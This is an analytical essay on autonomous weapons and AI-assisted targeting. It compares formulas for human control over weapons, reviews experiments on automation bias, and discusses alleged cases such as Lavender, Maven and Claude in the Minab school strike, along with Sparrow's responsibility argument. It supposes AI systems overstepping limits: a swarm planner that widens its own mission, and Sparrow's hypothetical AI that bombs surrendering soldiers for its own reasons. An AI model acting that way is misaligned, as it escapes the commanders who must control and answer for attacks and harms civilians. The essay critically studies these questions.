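Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that people are unreliable too. Soldiers misidentify vehicles, fire on their own side and make worse decisions when they are exhausted or afraid. People also approve mistaken proposals from machines. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, insisting on people will lead to more deaths, and demanding near-perfect machines would be unreasonable.

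This is a good reply to anyone who wants a machine that never fails. The law requires feasible precautions, not perfection. But the reply supports autonomous weapons only if machines make fewer mistakes than people, and the studies above cannot show whether they do. Neither Drinkall nor Jensen and colleagues collected human answers. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with experts, but they measured how aggressively each played a wargame, not how often each picked the wrong target, and the models they used are now obsolete.

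A fair comparison would give people and software the same scenes, information and time to decide. It would count the targets each missed as well as the wrong objects each attacked, since a system can avoid every wrongful attack by never firing. It would also record how much harm each mistake caused, because one attack on a full bus is worse than ten on empty trucks.

The scenes should include rare and confusing ones, where experience of the world matters most. A soldier who has never seen a wedding convoy on a military road may still work out what it is, while software may have only the shape of the vehicles to use. The software will probably do better in other scenes, such as when two aircraft differ only in a faint pattern in a radar signal.

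A machine with a lower error rate than soldiers can still hit more wrong targets if it leads an army to attack more often. Suppose soldiers hit the wrong target in 1 of every 100 attacks and a machine in 1 of every 200. If cheap drones let the army make 4,000 attacks instead of 1,000, the number of attacks on wrong targets rises from 10 to 20. The extra attacks might shorten the war and save lives overall, but that claim needs its own evidence.

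Machines running the same software can also make the same mistake at the same time. If one soldier mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, other soldiers may not, but forty drones with the same software could all do so on the same afternoon. Two forces with the same average error rate can therefore have very different risks of disaster, so a fair comparison would report error rates on the worst days as well as the average.

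The alternative to an autonomous weapon is usually a person who uses the same software and decides whether to attack. Tests should therefore compare people alone, software alone, and people using the software. If the software alone does as well as people using it in the conditions where the military intends to use it, reliability is not a reason to keep a person in the loop there. If people using the software do better, the military has to weigh the mistakes that human review prevents against the time it takes.

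## What "meaningful human control" means

Campaigners and many diplomats call for "meaningful human control", by which they mean that people must have enough understanding, time and power over an attack for it to count as their decision. They disagree about how much is enough, and the Pentagon, a UN expert group and a team of researchers in Australia each prefer a different phrase. Whether a person should decide on an attack depends on more than the error rate, because the law of armed conflict places its duties on people, and a person who decides can weigh the reasons for a strike and answer for it afterwards.

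### From a British campaign to the UN

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). The group is named after the treaty article that requires states to check whether a new weapon is lawful. By 2014 the phrase was a central theme of talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini) credits the group with making human control central to the debate.

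Article 36 (2016) started from two premises. One is that people broadly reject a machine that uses force with no human control. The other is that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding what is happening, is not really in control. Some human control is therefore necessary, and it has to be substantial. The group chose "meaningful" to mark that threshold but did not specify where it lies. The phrase is stricter than terms such as "human in the loop", which don't address how much thought goes into an approval.

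Heather Roff of Arizona State University and Richard Moyes of Article 36 drafted a more detailed version for a UN meeting in April 2016. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, proposed four conditions:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate.
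- People act in time and can still intervene in time.
- People are accountable to a certain standard. Article 36 includes those who build and maintain the system as well as the commander.

A commander who sends drones to attack rocket launchers in a valley might meet all four conditions. She has seen in tests how the software treats farm trucks, she has a picture of the valley from ten minutes ago, she can recall the drones, and the army records who approved what. If the picture is two days old, she doesn't meet the condition on information, however good the software is.

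The group Article 36's full phrase was "meaningful human control over individual attacks". International humanitarian law places the duty to take precautions on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and Article 36 argues that only people can fulfill that duty. An attack may include several strikes on several objects, but it must have some limits in space and time. On this reading, a machine may not go from one attack to the next unless a person makes a new legal judgment.

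Without such limits, a commander could treat a two-day hunt across a province as a single attack. She could then approve it based on the total harm she expected, without considering the individual strikes, some of which might be unlawful. Article 36 worries that autonomous weapons will gradually stretch the idea of an attack in this way. It doubts that national weapon reviews would prevent this, because the reviewers would be applying the same stretched idea. The group does not claim that existing law clearly imposes a narrow limit, so it wants states to agree on one.

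### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, gave the phrase a theoretical basis in 2018, drawing on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. As Liu and Xu summarise that account, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons, especially strong ones. A driver who would brake for a child in the road meets the condition on reasons, but a driver having a seizure does not, because the child's presence does not affect what the car does.

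Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this idea to machines together with the people who build and use them. Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Their tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept responsibility for its effects.

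One way to test for tracking is to ask what the system would have done if there had been a strong reason not to attack. Suppose a drone finds a rocket launcher whose crew have climbed down and are waving a white flag. It identifies the launcher correctly, destroys it and kills the crew. The commander would have held fire, because soldiers who surrender are no longer lawful targets, but nothing in the software responds to surrender. The attack fails the tracking test even though the drone hit the kind of object it was programmed to find.

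An attack can fail the tracing condition even if it hits a lawful target. Suppose a supplier replaces the model in a drone unit's software. The supplier's engineers know that the new model confuses launchers with cranes in snow, but they don't know where the unit will fly. The officer on duty knows that the drones will fly over a snowy valley but thinks they still use the old model. The drones destroy a launcher, but they might have attacked a crane, and nobody understood that risk well enough to take responsibility for it. Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models would probably make such gaps in knowledge more common.

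Neither condition requires a person to approve each target. A ship's defence gun in automatic mode could satisfy both if its crew understand it and use it only where nothing but a missile would approach at a missile's speed. A system with a person in the loop could fail both if that person approves a strike based on one blurred image. The theory therefore fits ordinary intuitions about responsibility better than classifying weapons by whether a person is in the loop.

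Tracking is hard to use as a test, though. The commander, the engineer and the lawyer may have different reasons, and nobody can list in advance every reason not to attack. Current language models would probably struggle with tracking in any case, since those that Jensen and colleagues tested often gave different answers to the same prompt, even though the reasons in it had not changed.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

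The Pentagon's formula comes from Directive 3000.09, which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and the level can vary with the weapon. For a ship's gun, that judgment may consist of deciding when to switch on automatic mode. The directive separately requires the people who use a weapon to act with appropriate care and obey the law of war.

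Liu and Xu report that the United States has criticised "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous. The criticism is fair, but "appropriate" is no more precise. A better argument for the American wording is that "control" suggests an ability to steer or stop a weapon after launch. An artillery crew can use good judgment in firing a shell even though it cannot recall the shell afterwards.

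The formula suits the Pentagon because it leaves officials free to approve new kinds of weapon case by case. It also suits suppliers, and both OpenAI's July principles and Google's contract use similar wording. Its main weakness is that it sets no minimum level of human judgment. If the department decides that a general order to a swarm involves enough judgment, outsiders can't use the formula to show that the department is wrong.

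### The Geneva wording

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the convention in a Group of Governmental Experts. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft as of that December, combines the American noun with the campaigners': "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The draft lists five measures that states should take:

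- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects.
- Ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.
- Ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
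- Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

These are the most concrete limits in any of the formulas, although the draft gives no numbers and uses "should" rather than "must". A person need not be watching during the attack. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair had asked whether people could control the system indirectly, for instance before it selects a target.

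He also moved the phrase from the draft's section on existing law to its section on obligations specific to these weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The change made it easier to argue that human control is a new duty. Turkey rejected that interpretation in September 2026, saying that the phrase sets no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript of the session.

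The group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text still treats human control and judgment as necessary to comply with the law. But the group removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which had covered most of what Article 36 wanted from the technology. It also cut the references to ethics and to design and development. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states", including Russia and the United States.

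Word order may matter too. A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged governments to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". American and Turkish diplomats afterwards spoke of "control and human judgment". If that is the adopted wording, a government could argue that an automatic device, such as a self-destruct timer, counts as control. This inference rests on machine-generated transcripts, and Human Rights Watch describes the text as affirming human control.

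Governments support the wording for different reasons. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript from the following week, records their explanations. The American delegate praised the group for explaining why control and human judgment are necessary to comply with the law. Russia accepted human control but wanted each state to choose its form. Italy noted that people can exercise control "directly or indirectly". Austria, which wants humans to always remain in control, found the result well below its expectations. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control.

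There is therefore more agreement on the phrase "meaningful human control" than on what it means. The two-year process agreed on in November leaves open whether the result will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### "Meaningful human command"

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would drop the word "control". They take the term "meaningful human command" from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed that commanders write instructions in advance for what a weapon may do, much as patients do for their medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, a practice common in Western armies in which a commander states a mission's purpose, desired result and limits, and subordinates work out how to achieve that result.

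They argue against treating control as constant supervision, which fails when the enemy jams the radio link and slows down a machine that the army often chose for its speed. Armies also already assign responsibility through command, so a general answers for an operation without controlling each rifle. Under their proposal, people would set the machine's purpose and limits, and the machine would carry out the task within a range of operation that testers had certified.

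They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander picks one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a 7% detour. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the detour partway through, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

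Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as a success for mission command. The same behaviour would be alarming in an attack. If a planner with permission to strike five vehicles lost its link and struck seven because that served the commander's purpose, the commander's later approval would not help anyone in the other two. The vehicle that took the detour also had a good reason to continue, since delay could have killed the soldier, whereas a machine that loses contact before a strike can usually hold its fire.

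The story is also weak evidence that machines can follow a commander's intent. Bunker had earlier answered "yes and no" on whether shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative apply to machines. Hepworth and colleagues changed each answer to "yes", largely because the fictional vehicle managed all four.

A lieutenant who receives a general order has legal duties of her own and must refuse to carry out a plainly unlawful one, while a machine has no such duties. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, does not carry over to machines. They propose to rely instead on testing, training and limits that reflect the commander's ethical and legal constraints. But they do not try to predict each of the machine's actions, whereas Article 36 makes predictability a condition of control.

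### Three systems under four formulas

Three of the six systems classified earlier best show how the formulas differ. The table uses the hardest version of the swarm planner, in which the commander orders it to clear a valley of air defences without specifying the targets. For Geneva, the table uses the December 2025 draft, whose measures are more specific than what is known of the adopted text. The table's entries are interpretations, since none of the formulas' supporters has published a ruling on these cases.

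| | Meaningful human control | Appropriate human judgment (US) | Judgement and control (Geneva draft) | Meaningful human command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-hunting munition | Passes against a known radar in a small area; probably fails on a long, wide search | Can pass, after senior review | Passes with limits on area and time and a way to disable itself | Passes if tested for that use |
| Language-model swarm planner | Fails, because the model chooses the objectives and moves from one attack to the next | Unsettled; officials could approve it | Passes only within firm limits, and fails if the model widens its own mission | Passes if it stays within the commander's intent |
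| Target-list generator with human approval | Fails if the approver does not understand the target | Does not apply to the software | Does not apply, because a person intervenes | Passes; the person ordering the strike has command |

The formulas differ least on the radar-seeking munition, because a military radar seldom becomes a civilian object. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and lists military radars among them. Under that rule, autonomous weapons could not attack a bus that carries troops in the morning and commuters in the afternoon. But if the commander does not know whether there is a radar in the area, it is hard to see how she has judged an attack on a specific objective, as Article 36 requires.

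The definitions differ most on the swarm planner. Hepworth and colleagues explicitly foresee a machine that splits a mission into parts and delegates them to other machines. Article 36 rules out a machine that sets its own military objective without human authorisation. Under the Geneva draft, much depends on what counts as a significant change of mission. A model that adds a radio mast to its list because the air-defence crews use it has arguably widened the mission by itself. France listed limits on such changes among the points missing from the text adopted in September, so even this safeguard may have been dropped.

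The American and Geneva formulas do not cover the target-list generator, because a person orders each strike. Yet if that person approves names without looking into them, the machine has in effect chosen the targets. Article 36 meant its premise about the fire button for this situation. Tracing also covers it, because an approver who does not understand the software cannot take responsibility for what it proposes. Establishing how often people approve names this way requires evidence, but a government that adopted the American or Geneva formula would not have to find out.

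### Is the phrase too vague to be law?

The word "meaningful" is too vague for states to know what a rule requiring meaningful human control would forbid. An ICRC (2018) post noted that the phrase had no agreed definition, and it still has none. Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" would be just as vague until states specify the control they require. This is true, but it doesn't make "meaningful" any clearer. Article 36 has never claimed that the phrase is ready for a treaty, and calls it a "placeholder" in *Evaluating human control*.

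Defenders can also point to the proportionality rule, whose key word, "excessive", is vague too. Armies still train officers to apply it, and courts have ruled on it. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. A court could similarly ask whether a reasonable commander would have thought she knew enough about a weapon and its surroundings to launch it.

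This reply shows that a vague standard can be law, but proportionality requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, while "meaningful" does not indicate what to measure. Governments also rarely agree that a particular attack was disproportionate. They would probably have similar trouble with a new vague rule, which Russia wants every state to apply in its own way.

The best solution is probably to combine the general standard with specific limits, as traffic law does when it sets a speed limit and also requires drivers to take care. A treaty could require meaningful control and also, for example, forbid a weapon to search for more than an hour or make more than five attacks without a new human judgment. Any such limit would be too strict for the open sea and too lax for a town, so the treaty would still need the general standard.

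Eklund, in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found that the many definitions share common elements, which Hepworth and colleagues list as training and information, a real chance to intervene, thorough testing, and accountability. The choice of words may matter less than the campaign's history suggests. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asks for a ban on systems that inherently lack such control and accepts either the organisation's own phrase or the Geneva one.

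### Control before the attack

Another objection is that the debate concentrates on the wrong moment. Hepworth and colleagues point out that people make a chain of decisions before any weapon is deployed. Engineers choose what it learns to recognise, testers decide which error rate to accept, and commanders decide where to send it. These choices may matter more than whether someone presses a button at the end.

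The earlier example of the drone detector supports them. In a province with few launchers, 9% of the objects it flagged were targets. A reviewer who approved every real target and caught half of the mistakes would raise that share to only 16%. Sending the same drones after an armoured column on an abandoned road would raise it to 91% without a reviewer.

Supporters of meaningful human control can accept most of this. Article 36's conditions begin with the design of the technology, and tracing can lead back to an engineer as well as to an officer. But engineers cannot account for facts that arise after the design is finished, such as a family taking shelter in the target an hour before the strike. The faster the facts can change, the later the last human judgment has to come. A judgment made hours before the strike may be good enough when the target is a missile over open sea, but even ten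 minutes may be too long when it is a truck on a public road.

Control through design is also weakest for the commercial models that the Pentagon wants to use without limits. The maker of a radar-hunting munition decides which signals it will attack and tests it against them, but the maker of a general language model makes no such decisions and may not know that an army is using the model to direct drones. If such a model chooses the targets, its designers have made very few of the judgments that the objection credits to them, so nearly all of the human control has to come from its users.

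## When human approval is control in name only

Those users mostly control a system by approving the targets it proposes, one at a time. An officer can approve every attack this way and still decide very little.

Suppose a headquarters wants to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of a war, and four officers, each working twelve hours, have to approve the list. Together they have 2,880 minutes, or 2 minutes and 53 seconds per target if nobody eats, rests or discusses a hard case. If two officers must sign for each target, each has 86 seconds to review it. Giving every target half an hour of one officer's time would take 42 officers.

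An officer can confirm in three minutes that the coordinates match the building in the photograph. Finding out whether the building is still a barracks takes longer and requires evidence from another source. If the description, photograph and recommendation all come from one system, the officer can check only whether they agree with each other. The officer may also have a reason not to check closely, because they would have to explain why a real rocket launcher got away if they rejected it, but would share the blame for a wrong target with the analysts, lawyers and commander.

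### Experiments on automation bias

Even an officer with enough time and evidence may accept a machine's recommendation without checking it carefully enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. This bias can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission).

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for errors of commission and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Each participant judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from their wings and tails, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant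 could switch answers.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, and the public 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI.

Even these rates are probably too low. The analysis covers almost exactly as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it apparently includes rounds where the advice matched the participant's first answer and the participant had no reason to switch. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers in the experiment were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice overturned a right answer about 11% of the time for cadets and 35% for the public. The same problem affects the paper's finding that both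 groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, since many of those participants may already have been right.

The comparison is still encouraging for the military, because the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that training was the reason. The cadets also did not face fatigue, danger or a superior demanding more targets. They were nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a human. This is sensible if the description is accurate, but headquarters staff may well assume that any system the army has bought has been thoroughly tested.

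In an earlier study, *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues showed more than 500 people a rapid series of images, then asked them to recall whether a target was an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire. When a robot disagreed at random, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They had only their memory of a brief image, whereas participants in the easier aircraft rounds could check the picture against a guide. The two studies differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that people defer much more when they cannot check for themselves.

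The West Point experiment could not measure errors of omission. In a classic 1999 study of those errors, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students whose automated aid failed to announce certain events caught 59% of them, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people make more such mistakes with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Operators may therefore give the least scrutiny to a targeting system with a good record.

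### Lavender in Gaza

Israel's use of a system called Lavender is the best-known alleged case of approval without real judgment. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group, and early in the war it marked up to 37,000 of them as suspected militants. The army reportedly approved the use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a sample and found about 90% of the names correct.

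One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man, and that he had "zero added-value as a human". Another described constant pressure to produce more targets. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. The investigation did not establish how many of those people the army attacked.

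The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently examine each target under international law and its own directives.

The dispute is therefore about what the system did and how long officers spent on each name, not whether it existed or was used in intelligence work. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If so, much of the responsibility would shift from hurried officers to whoever set the confidence threshold. But the officers may still have had little to decide, because an officer who is allowed to reject a name only if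 it falls below a threshold is applying someone else's decision.

### Maven and the Minab school

The evidence on Maven in the Iran war is more recent and comes from more people, though much of it still relies on anonymous sources. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran.

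Counts of the dead differ. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Iranian state media gave a count of 168 children and 14 teachers, while Amnesty International counted 156 people, 120 of them children. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Human Rights Watch cites a total of at least 175 from Iranian authorities. Some of the confusion may come from the number 168. Iranian officials gave it for children alone, according to Reuters (2026), but Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) gives it as the minimum for everyone killed.

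The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, but it was walled off from the base years before the strike. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reports that satellite images from December 2025 show people in front of the school and fresh paint on its walls and grounds. The school also had its own website. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not possess.

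Most of the claims about AI in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) come from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg. By their account, the site was still classified as a Guard facility when staff entered it into Maven, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took several minutes. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

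The officials also said that some staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why. If so, this was an error of omission, in which staff took the lack of a warning to mean that the information had been checked. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

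CNN's sources described nearly the opposite failure. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old information, but commanders in a hurry set them aside (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in the databases but not in Maven, or if different people saw them. The difference matters because training against automation bias might help staff who trust software too much, but would do little to stop a commander who sees a warning and goes ahead.

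Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have been another safeguard. The Pentagon had cut their numbers by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site. A review was not mandatory, and the officials did not know whether it would have caught the mistake.

No public evidence shows that software decided on the attack by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Retired General David Petraeus also believes that a human made the final decision. They may well be right, but that wouldn't show that the person had a fair chance of discovering the school.

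The UN mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes.

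The Pentagon's own report could settle several of these points. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In late November, the Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike, according to a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic.

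### Amodei's answer and the gap in the limits

Claude's part in the strike is unknown. Military Times reports that Maven used Claude to rank targets by importance and to draft legal justifications for strikes. If Claude drafted a justification for striking the school, it probably relied on the same false label as the rest of the file. A lawyer who read the draft would then have had another document supporting the strike, but no new evidence.

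Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what part Claude had played, but he still defended the use. He said he thought the military had obeyed Anthropic's principle that "a human makes the final decision", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). He also said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", according to Paul's *Amodei smiles awkwardly, says Claude use in strike that killed 120 girls* (2026).

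The Next Web objects that Amodei cannot know whether anyone obeyed the principle without knowing how the military used the model. This is a good objection, though Amodei did qualify his claim with "I think". He is probably right about the limits themselves, because Anthropic forbade lethal autonomous warfare and, as far as anyone has shown, people ordered this strike.

His answer shows a large gap in the limits at the centre of the dispute. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented anything that officials have described at Minab. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor OpenAI's contract term on directing autonomous weapons covers target lists that a person approves. OpenAI's July principles come closest to covering them, but the company judges whether a reviewer can really assess the output.

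A ban on letting software release weapons could encourage hurried approval, because an army could keep a human in the loop by having an officer press a button for each attack. At 20 seconds per target, one officer can approve 2,160 targets in twelve hours, about twice as many as American forces hit on the first day in Iran.

The ban would still do some good, because even a hurried officer may notice a playground and stop the attack, while nobody can stop a swarm that has lost its radio link. But governments that worry about people losing control over attacks should worry at least as much about target lists, which armies already use on a large scale.

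### Could the same tools prevent mistakes?

Software can also correct people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If the crew had trusted the system more, the passengers might have lived.

The Minab strike supports the case for better software. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame because they had maintained the outdated data. A program that compared each target's label with recent satellite images might have found the football pitch, and one that searched every intelligence system might have found the analyst's note. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The function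 has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work, though nobody has published how many it caught or missed. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

Such a function could reduce errors considerably. It could also give staff more reason to assume the system has already checked everything, so testers should measure how many mistakes people and software catch together.

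Software could also free up time for checking targets. If it cut the time needed to prepare a target from three hours to five minutes, it would save about 2,900 working hours over 1,000 targets. If the army used only a tenth of that time for extra checks, every target would get another 17 minutes, about six times what the four officers had.

In Iran, commanders seem to have used the speed mainly to strike more targets sooner. Jack Shanahan, who led the original Project Maven, warned at a Stanford workshop in June that an army may have a thousand targets, "but are they the right targets?" A fast first day may save lives by destroying weapons before the enemy can use them. This is a serious argument for striking missile launchers quickly, but a much weaker one for rushing to strike a fixed building that nobody had looked at properly for years.

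### Signs that an approval is real

An army that claims to keep people in control could show it with records that its targeting software can easily produce.

| What to check | Sign of real control | How the check can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Doubtful cases get much more time than clear ones | An average can hide very fast approvals |
| Independent evidence | The approver sees recent evidence that the proposing system did not use | Two reports may rest on the same old record |
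| Rejection rate | Approvers reject at least as many proposals as later audits find to be wrong | They may be rejecting the wrong ones |
| Freedom to refuse | A refusal stops the strike until someone answers the objection | An army may allow refusals on paper and punish them in practice |

Averages are especially misleading for review time. The four officers could approve 900 targets in 20 seconds each and spend nearly 26 minutes on each of the other 100, and their average would still be 2 minutes and 53 seconds. That may be sensible if the 900 are radars in open desert, but not if they are buildings in towns. An auditor would need to know what each target was and how long the officers spent on it.

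Evidence is independent only if it could have shown that the original label was wrong. At Minab, a second printout from the same database would have repeated the mistake, while a recent photograph or the school's website could have exposed it. Before a planned war, there is usually time to check fixed sites this way. According to CNN's sources, staff updated mobile and more threatening targets first. That was a reasonable way to set priorities, but it did not justify striking the rest unchecked.

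A low rejection rate can mean that the list is excellent or that nobody is reading it. If an audit finds that 10% of proposals are wrong, as +972 Magazine reported for Lavender, approvers should reject 100 of every 1,000. Approvers who reject only ten have let at least 90 mistakes through. Those who reject 100 may have found every mistake or none. Trainers can find out which by planting known errors in exercise lists and counting how many the approvers catch. They should do this only in exercises, since a planted target on a live list could lead to a real strike.

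Freedom to refuse is the hardest of these to measure. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people usually blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which should make it easier to refuse a doubtful strike. But when officers are ordered to hit 1,000 targets in a day, every refusal counts as a shortfall. An auditor can check what happened to officers who refused and to the targets they rejected. A refusal has no effect if the same building appears on another officer's screen an hour later with no new evidence.

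## Who answers for an attack that no person decided

When an officer approves a wrong target after 20 seconds, investigators can at least question that officer. If a weapon selected the target itself, they may find only the person who switched it on, perhaps a day earlier, without knowing whom it would kill. Philosophers disagree about whether that person, or anyone else, can fairly be blamed.

### Sparrow's argument

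Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that nobody can be held responsible for such an attack. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The AI attacks them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because it has misidentified them. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face the charge when an AI does it.

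1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, because a system that learns may act in ways they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot, because the commander's orders do not determine which targets the weapon chooses.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish something that does not suffer.
5. There is no one else to hold responsible.
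6. An army may therefore not use such a weapon.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He thinks that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that no one is to blame for some accidents, so a weapon fails his test only if its use typically leaves nobody responsible.

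He accepts that a commander answers for a stray artillery shell, and that the weapons of 2007 were similar enough to artillery for the same rule to apply. But he thinks the rule becomes unfair to the commander once a weapon really chooses its own targets.

Sparrow's argument requires a machine that is independent enough to relieve its commander of blame but too limited to be blamed itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that this combination is incoherent, and it does look odd. Sparrow's best answer is that child soldiers are already in this position. They make their own decisions in battle, their commanders do not fully control them, and they are too young to bear full responsibility.

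The comparison also helps his critics, because the law does hold adults responsible for sending children to fight. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga for using child soldiers, not for each person they killed. A law on autonomous weapons could similarly make it a crime to launch one that nobody understands well enough.

### Who else could answer

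The most common reply is that the commander can answer for the attack, because an autonomous weapon is a tool and whoever releases it is responsible for the risk. If a commander knows that a weapon behaves unpredictably and sends it over a town anyway, she is reckless, and it is fair to blame her for the result. If she has good reason to think it will behave predictably, she has roughly as much control as an artillery officer. Either way, Sparrow's third premise seems false in most cases. It remains true of rare surprises that no reasonable commander could have foreseen, but Sparrow accepts such accidents with other weapons.

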